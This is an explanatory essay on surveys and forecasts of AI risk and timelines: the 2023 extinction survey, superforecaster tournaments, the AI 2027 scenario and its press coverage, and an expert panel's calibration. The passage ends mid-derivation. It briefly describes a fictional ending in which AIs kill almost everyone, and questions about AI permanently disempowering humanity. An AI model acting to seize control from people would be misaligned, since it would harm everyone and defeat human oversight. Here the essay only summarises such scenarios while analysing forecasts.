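Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

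Only the overall-impact question contains that assumption. A researcher who thinks such machines impossible could answer 0% on the other three. The assumption can't explain the high answers, since more people gave 10% or more on those three questions. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, has published replies to this and other criticisms. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

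Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the team asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or the time frame. He also thought that such vague ideas distract from harms that AI is already causing. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this need not take attention away from other subjects.

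Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms has some merit, but a more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates. The control question outlines a mechanism, and respondents gave it the highest probabilities.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and he was plainly right. The team did not ask them to justify their numbers and estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. A more dedicated analysis would often be better than acting on the exact figures.

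The most serious objection is to the word "extinction", because the team asked about extinction and "disempowerment" in one question. A respondent who thinks AI might permanently take power from humanity but leave everyone alive would give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Grace explains that the team wanted to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's control of its future. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that it may be a small part. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments. She also accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" may mislead people.

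Both versions of the paper put the three questions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so a journalist who dropped "disempowerment" was using a shorthand that the researchers also used.

### Objections to the sample

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out the leading AI ethics conferences. She had ignored the invitation because she saw it as one more email asking for work. She guessed that the people who replied would be more junior or especially keen to be heard.

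Senior researchers were less likely to respond to the survey, as guessed. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who worked in industry were 61% as likely. But seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes, so the shortage of senior researchers probably did not move the median much.

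It is harder to rule out that people who were keen to be heard skewed the result. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried. Her best evidence is that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought about them a lot had a median of 9%. If people who were already anxious about AI had raised the median to 5%, it should be lower among researchers who had thought little about the subject.

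This does not rule out every kind of bias. About 85% of the researchers who received the invitation never answered. The team could compare their citations and employers with those of the respondents, but could not compare their opinions.

A self-selected audience can give very different numbers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put an adapted version of the general question to people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. They were also instructed to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. These results show why the survey team kept its invitation vague, and why a median means little without a description of who answered.

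Other critics pointed out that several of the survey's funders support effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please funders, and that much of the survey's funding was spent on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

A result from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, raises a doubt about the percentages themselves. In 2023 the Institute reported on a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

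The Institute then gave people from the same sample a different questionnaire. This time, the Institute first gave them examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median chance of extinction from any cause was now about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

The two questionnaires differed in both their examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more. A box for a percentage could lead people to give numbers between 1 and 99, and odds of 1 in 300,000 could lead them to give very small ones. The lower answer is not obviously the better one. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause in the Institute's tournament, 150,000 times the graduates' second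 answer.

Grace and colleagues list the experiment among their caveats and accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent. Grace has since given several reasons to doubt that this effect invalidates the 5% median. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny probability.

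These two arguments prove too much, because they apply equally well to the college graduates, who did give a median of 5% on one questionnaire and 1 in 15 million on the other. This can happen without anyone rounding a tiny number. Most people have no settled probability of extinction, and they may build one from whatever the questionnaire offers them.

Her other reasons are stronger. To her knowledge, nobody had seen such an effect more than once, and AI researchers handle probabilities more often than most graduates do. If seeing examples of rare events permanently moved people to very low numbers, respondents who had thought hard about the subject should have given lower answers than the rest, but their answers were similar or somewhat higher. They may have thought hard about it because they were already worried, though, which weakens this evidence.

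A "1 in X" effect would change the mean very little if it affected only the cautious half of the sample. If everyone who answered the general question with less than 10% really meant zero, the median would fall to zero. The mean would still be at least 7.7%, because 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, including 5% who answered 70% or more. To bring the mean close to 1 in 15 million, the researchers who answered 10%, 50% and 70% would have to change their answers too. Giving a random half of the AI researchers the second questionnaire would test the size of the effect directly.

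### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament to get beyond quick answers. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. Participants forecast a list of risks, argued with one another in writing, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

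The journal version of the AI researchers' survey gives the tournament's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals for each median:

| Group | Median | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological-risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

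There were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was much larger for nearer dates. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%.

If the Institute had pooled all 162 people's forecasts and published the median, it would have fallen between the lowest and highest group medians, 0.38% and 4.75%. Its exact value would have depended on how many people from each group took part. Superforecasters made up 54% of the 162, partly because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If more experts had stayed, the published risk of extinction would have been higher without anyone changing their forecast.

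A combined median would also have hidden how little the discussion changed the forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. If the forecasts had been noisy guesses at a single quantity, they should have moved closer together as people pooled what they knew. The Institute also found surprisingly high agreement between the participants who were most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. The two camps expected much the same near future but disagreed about where it led, so the next few years were unlikely to show which of them was right.

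People within each group disagreed far more than the medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examined all the individual forecasts. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%, almost 400,000 times as high. A 0.38% median doesn't show this spread, and its narrow confidence interval may suggest that the forecasters largely agreed.

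All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the participants might answer differently now. The tournament is still the best evidence that careful argument between informed people does not by itself shrink a disagreement this large.

### Whether anyone should publish such medians

Dietterich concludes that useful answers will come from research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, and he would fund that instead of more polls. The blog *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and argues that acting on probabilities of extinction is a mistake because they are so uncertain and have so little evidence behind them.

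Grace gives two reasons for publication. First, people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and the survey shows that this assumption was wrong. Second, every decision about whether to hurry or regulate a technology already depends on somebody's guess about the future. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, adds that people find it much harder to work out what they disagree about without a set of reference probabilities.

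The critics are right that these surveys do not measure the risk. Among college graduates, changing the questionnaire can lower the probability by a factor of 750,000, so the surveys' estimate is too unreliable for a cost-benefit calculation, even to one significant figure. But Grace's first argument depends only on how many researchers take the danger seriously, and that count is fairly reliable. More than half gave at least 5% on all four questions, and the researchers who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median as everyone else.

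A median is a poor way to report such divided opinions. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" presents them as a single estimate of the risk and leaves out disempowerment. A sentence about as long as many of the news summaries could avoid both mistakes: "Of 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or less, and 47% put it at 10% or more." For the tournament, the Institute's practice of giving each group a separate median is better than any combined figure, provided the range of answers within each group appears beside it.

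## The AI 2027 scenario and the confusion of most likely year with median

On April 3, 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about the next few years of AI. In the story, a fictional American company's AI agents learn to automate coding in early 2027. The agents speed up the research that produces their successors, and by about the turn of 2028 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI.

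Many readers and newspapers took the AI 2027 scenario as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, but none of its five authors had a median that early.

### Where the year came from

From December 2022 until January 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team began the first draft in January 2024, so the scenario initially matched its lead author's median. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published.

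The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, disclosed the change on publication day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, and that nearly everyone on the team thought 2027 was at or close to the most likely year.

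| Author | Most likely year, April 2025 | Median, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | around 2027 or 2028 | 2031 |
| Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean | around 2027 or 2028 | late 2020s or early 2030s |

Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast. Someone who had seen only the title or the scenario's website could easily miss this. The foreword described the story as the authors' "best guess" and as one of many possible futures. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

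### Why the most likely year comes before the median

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI in early 2026 closely resembles the invented expert's forecast near the start of this subject, with its most likely year of 2028 and its median of 2030:

| Part of the distribution | Date |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 |
| Most likely year | 2028 (27% chance of arrival by then) |
| Median | 2030 |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 |

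Kokotajlo therefore thought that AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2028, its most likely year. These figures also imply that the probability of AGI arriving in 2028 itself was between 11% and 17%. It was at most 17% because at least 10% falls before the end of 2027. It was at least 11% because about 23% falls in 2029 and 2030 together, and neither year can be more likely than 2028.

The distribution is skewed because an arrival date can't be earlier than today but has no upper limit. If an event is expected in four years, fast progress can bring it forward by at most four years, but a missing idea, a shortage of chips or a new law could delay it by decades. The long tail of late dates moves the median later but doesn't change the most likely year. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence, a harder milestone, ran from 2027 to 2195.

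The same asymmetry makes detailed scenarios reach their endpoint earlier than the median. Suppose a technology needs three consecutive steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A scenario that uses the most likely outcome at every step takes three years. But the chance that all three steps take one year is only 22%, and both the median and the most likely total are five years.

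Lifland described a related problem on the podcast. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a story that always follows the more likely outcome contains nothing extraordinary, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He said the team had tried to avoid making the story too normal, but probably hadn't gone far enough.

### What the newspapers compared in January 2026

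In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with its own website. In January several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date for AI doom. The group replied with a list of their errors, which fall into three kinds:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- They compared the authors' old most likely year with new figures based on medians, and reported the gap as a change of mind.
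- They treated the dates that the new website displayed by default as Kokotajlo's, although those dates came from Lifland's settings.

The Guardian was among the outlets the group named for all three. The Irish Examiner ran the same article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The charge of implying confidence is a little harsh here, because the article mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But it then makes the faulty comparison, reporting that the authors now expect autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". It also gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A few paragraphs later it quotes Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", from which the reporter should have seen that 2027 was the wrong starting point.

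*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median for coding at that time in late 2029, so the early 2030s were not his date for coding either.

The website calculated 2034 by setting every input of the model to its median value, so it was not strictly anyone's median. In the three-step example above, each step has a median of one year, so this method gives three years, while the true median is five. The group notes that the two results can also differ significantly in its own model.

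The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* makes the same comparison and reports "about a three-year delay", but the dates it gives for superintelligence, late 2027 and 2034, are about seven years apart. Comparing like with like gives smaller changes:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
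| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | end of 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | start of 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Old most likely year against the website's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Both men had moved to later dates, as the newspapers reported, but the last row of the table makes the change look two to seven times as large as it was.

Other reports made plainer mistakes. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) says Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but the scenario puts it in 2030, and only in one of its two endings. The Guardian gave the scenario's date as mid-2030, while TechCentral.ie gave it as "the mid-2030s".

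The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its new most likely year or its old medians very prominently. A hurried journalist would have seen 2027 in the title of one website and 2034 on the other. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a member wrote that the group had emailed every outlet and that one had replied, denying that anything was wrong.

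Even the group's own history of Kokotajlo's medians mixes definitions. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 figure was for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Anyone comparing forecasts over time has to check that the person, milestone, statistic and conditions are the same.

### Ord's argument for stating a broad range

The philosopher Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's distribution to argue that nobody should sum up such a forecast with one year. His argument goes roughly as follows:

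1. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI had a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow range must believe that most of these people are wrong.
2. Many of the forecasters are individually unsure, including those famous for early dates. So a reasonable person's distribution should be broad.
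3. No single year describes a broad, skewed distribution. The peak is a year by which the event probably won't have happened, and the median is an unremarkable point on the slope.
4. Listeners will hear "four years" as "between three and five". When the named year arrives, they feel entitled to complain that nothing has happened, and they write off the forecaster and everyone associated with the forecast.
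5. Forecasters should therefore give the range.

Ord added that a single date leads to bad plans. In Kokotajlo's distribution, transformative AI had a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after, and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in about two cases out of three.

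The third step is simple arithmetic, and the figures above confirm it. The first is more questionable because it assumes the experts are equally well placed, and someone with better evidence may be justified in giving a narrower range. The fourth is a claim about psychology for which Ord cited no experiment, although psychologists have tested how readers interpret ranges. The January coverage supports it, since newspapers treated 2027 as a fixed date that Kokotajlo had "rolled back", even though that year had not yet begun. Ord expected similar coverage in 2027 because so many outlets had reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

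Ord's advice is harder to follow in conversation. One reader told him that when friends asked for a date, most of them found "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" an arrival before 2030 and consider one before 2040 likely. The part about 2040 is good, but "can't rule out" suits a chance of 1% or 2%, and Kokotajlo's distribution gave roughly 40% for an arrival before 2030. Stating the percentage instead would fix this. Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities report the test scores of the students they admit.

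Ord also warned officials against treating a wide range as permission to pick whichever date they like. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk because it could plausibly not erupt.

### The case for a concrete story, and against the title

Lifland defended the scenario by arguing that vague claims are safer but less useful. Readers of a detailed story can point to the step they think is wrong, and the story feels more real than an abstract argument. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

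A detailed scenario can also be checked against what happens. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that on quantitative measures AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. A forecast of "some time between 2027 and 2050 or later" is too vague for that calculation.

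This is a good reason to put dates in the story, but a weaker reason to put one in the title, where it has no probability attached. One critic complained that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Another reader called it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year when the lead author's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland replied that using the most likely year is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Alexander estimated that 2027 fell within that range. The record on openness is mixed, since Alexander's blog explained the choice on the first day but the scenario's foreword did not explain it plainly until November.

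Other readers defended the title. One thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention. Another argued that if AI looked unremarkable at the end of 2027, calling the story "AI 2029" would not have helped.

Kokotajlo has since said that, of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. The team had surveyed its members on the name, and he had come to prefer a short title that included the year. The critics of the title have the stronger argument, because the team could have left the year out of the title and still kept every date in the story, and the misreading it spent January 2026 correcting began with the title.

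### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts reversed direction soon after the January articles appeared. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

Then on November 5 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Under the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance. His distribution was broad about dates but too narrow about the speed-up.

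Five days later Lifland and colleagues published their revision with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text is more careful:

| | Subtitle | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | an "intelligence explosion" | a superhuman AI researcher; separately, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Probability | "will happen" | "likely" in 2027 for the AI researcher; 35–65% before 2028 for the expert-beating AI |
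| Condition | none | no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's simpler models put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, so some of its own calculations fall outside the year in the subtitle. The subtitle also omits the condition that companies do not pause or slow down, which the same post urges them to do. If they did, the year could pass without an intelligence explosion and the forecast would not have been wrong, but few people who had seen only the subtitle would know that.

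The words "After All" also imply that the group was returning to an earlier forecast of 2027, but it had spent January explaining that it had never been confident about that year.

Some of the coverage was more careful than the subtitle. The headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: superhuman AI researcher may come as soon as next year". The article keeps the condition about a slowdown and notes that METR's 80% was a guess. It also makes a comparison that the January articles should have made, between the new forecast and the even odds Kokotajlo had previously given of reaching the same milestone before 2029.

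In the United States, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) had a headline in which experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is accurate, but "may" could mean a 1% chance or a 65% one.

Tadepalli (2026), a careful critic, quotes the 35–65% range correctly in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* but then overstates it as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". A forecaster at the bottom of that range thinks it will probably not happen by then. Tadepalli mainly objects to the step between the two milestones. METR's measurements of how fast AI is automating AI research are little evidence that the automated researchers will quickly surpass experts in fields where data are hard to collect. A reader who treats the milestones as one, as both the subtitle and the American headline encourage, would miss this disagreement.

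In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revision but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and warned against both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

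## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and a 23% that was not a probability

A standing panel can avoid the mismatched comparisons that followed *AI 2027* because its organizers ask the same people precisely worded questions more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, started one in June 2025.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three monthly surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one, 119 were AI policy researchers, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The Institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists write out their reasons. The Institute pays experts $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The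 median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the median respondent spent on AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of the respondents. The Institute reweights the answers to correct for this, and Murphy and colleagues found that the main results hardly changed. Profession doesn't explain why the panellists disagree either. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

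Asking the same people again also shows who has changed their mind, whereas two separate samples would show only the change in the average. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

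### What the Institute publishes with each median

When a question asks for a quantity, each panellist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The Institute can then publish several ranges alongside the median. For example, these are the experts' forecasts for the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030:

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the experts' medians | 18% | the middle answer |
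| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | spread between experts |
| Median of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% and 28% | a typical expert's own uncertainty |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | both together |

The second and third rows are almost identical here, so a reader who saw "9% to 30%" without a label couldn't tell whether the experts disagreed or were individually unsure. The pooled range is wider than either because it includes both the disagreement and the individual uncertainty.

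To pool the forecasts, the Institute fits a smooth curve to each panellist's three percentiles. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those bounded on only one side. It then averages the probabilities and uses the formula for total variance from the start of this subject to split the variance of the result into the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement. For work hours in 2030, the pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points, and the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance. That gives standard deviations of about 16 points for their own uncertainty and 15 points for their disagreement. The two combine to 22 points rather than 31 because their variances add.

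Across all the questions of this kind in the first three surveys, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. Among the public, own uncertainty accounted for 37%. In forecasts of 2030 sales of drugs discovered with AI, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance, compared with 47% for work hours. Disagreement accounted for a far smaller share among the European Central Bank's forecasters when they expected inflation to be on target.

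These shares are approximate. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the two outer percentiles, where the fitted curve alone determines how far the distribution extends. Variance depends heavily on distant outcomes, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. If the experts' real tails are longer than the fitted ones, their own uncertainty probably accounts for more than half of the variance.

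The main chart in the report's summary shades the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the experts' medians, and the caption says that these are not confidence intervals. A reader who misses the caption and takes the shaded area for the range of likely outcomes will see only the experts' disagreement, which is about half of the variance.

### The Millennium Prize question

The second survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the responses of 277 experts, who took part between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median forecast was a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

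The abstract of the panel's report gives only the 60%. The summary a few pages later adds that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. That extra sentence changes the message from "probably" to "experts disagree about whether this is likely". For 2030, the middle half of forecasts ran from 10% to 50%.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The problem is whether the equations for liquids and gases always have physically meaningful solutions, as Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026)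 describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Both descriptions fit the survey question, which requires only substantial assistance from AI.

The official answer may still be "No". Under the Institute's rules, the answer is "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by humans who testify to substantial help from AI. The Rundown AI noted that recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute had not been established as of 9 September, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI will not claim the prize. Todd, who sits on the panel, expects formal validation to take up to several years. A "No" for 2027 would then reflect the speed of the Clay Mathematics Institute's procedures, and a panellist who had foreseen the proof would lose points for that forecast.

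If we ignore the official rules, AI did what the median expert thought only 10% likely. That alone doesn't show whether the panel was well calibrated or overcautious. A perfectly calibrated panel that gave 10% to each of ten unrelated events would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

The early date makes the surprise bigger. If the median expert's 10% was spread evenly over the 27 months or so to the end of 2027, only about 4% of it fell before 8 September 2026. The result is also strong evidence about which panellists to believe. Take two experts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of the panel, who gave 50% and 10% by 2030. If we trusted them equally beforehand, we should now consider the first one's view five times as credible, because that expert gave five times the probability to what happened. A reader who saw only the published median of 20% couldn't make this comparison,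 and would conclude that the experts had failed to predict the event, although a quarter of them had given it at least even odds.

### The panel's accuracy on other questions

AI has also exceeded the panel's forecasts on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The results below come from Todd, the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

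| Question | Median expert's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed |

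Only about 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more on FrontierMath for 2030, so AI passed most of the panel's forecasts more than four years early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. The Institute itself wrote that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress in programming. It had earlier found the same tendency among experts and superforecasters on three older benchmarks.

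These underestimates may not be typical of the panel's forecasts. A forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, but it can't turn out too high until 2030, so underestimates show up first. It is too early to say, for example, whether the median expert was too high in expecting driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. The misses also have a common cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that many early forecasts, including his own, assumed that it might slow down again.

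Small benchmarks also add noise. A reader of the Institute's post on programming pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, so the jump to 33% meant that one model had solved five of them. Other models had already solved three between them, but none had solved more than one.

Most forecasters also rightly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, as Todd notes. But on questions about how soon AI will reach a technical milestone, the record supports giving more weight than the median does to the half of the panel that expects faster progress.

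### A share of the vote, reported as a chance

In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel, compress years of research into weeks and outperform any freelance software engineer. They contrasted the 23% with predictions by AI company heads as evidence that experts expected slower progress.

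After three pages of scenarios, the survey asked panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. The vote would let the Institute score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been.

Yarrow Bouchard was the first to spot the mismatch. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* compares it to an election forecast. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning the election could be 70% or 90%, and the 55% alone isn't enough to work it out.

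The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through what a careful forecaster should answer. Suppose this forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The panel in 2030 may misjudge what has happened, so the best answer depends on the question:

| Question | Assumption about the panel in 2030 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | none | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the most common choice? | it is, with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if not | 36% |
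| How likely is "rapid" to be the most common choice? | the panel is wrong 10% of the time either way | 28% |
| What share of 57 panellists will choose "rapid"? | 49 if progress is rapid, 11 if not | 35% |

The 36% is 0.23 × 0.9 plus 0.77 × 0.2. The last row is the average of 49 and 11 with the same weights, about 20 panellists out of 57. (titotal's text has 13 where the table has 11, but only 11 gives the answers in the post.) The Institute scores this question by squared error, so that average is the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 11 panellists or about 20%, because the forecaster thinks slower progress is more likely than not.

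The same arithmetic works in reverse, and shows how little the published 23% reveals. If p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it if it didn't, then:

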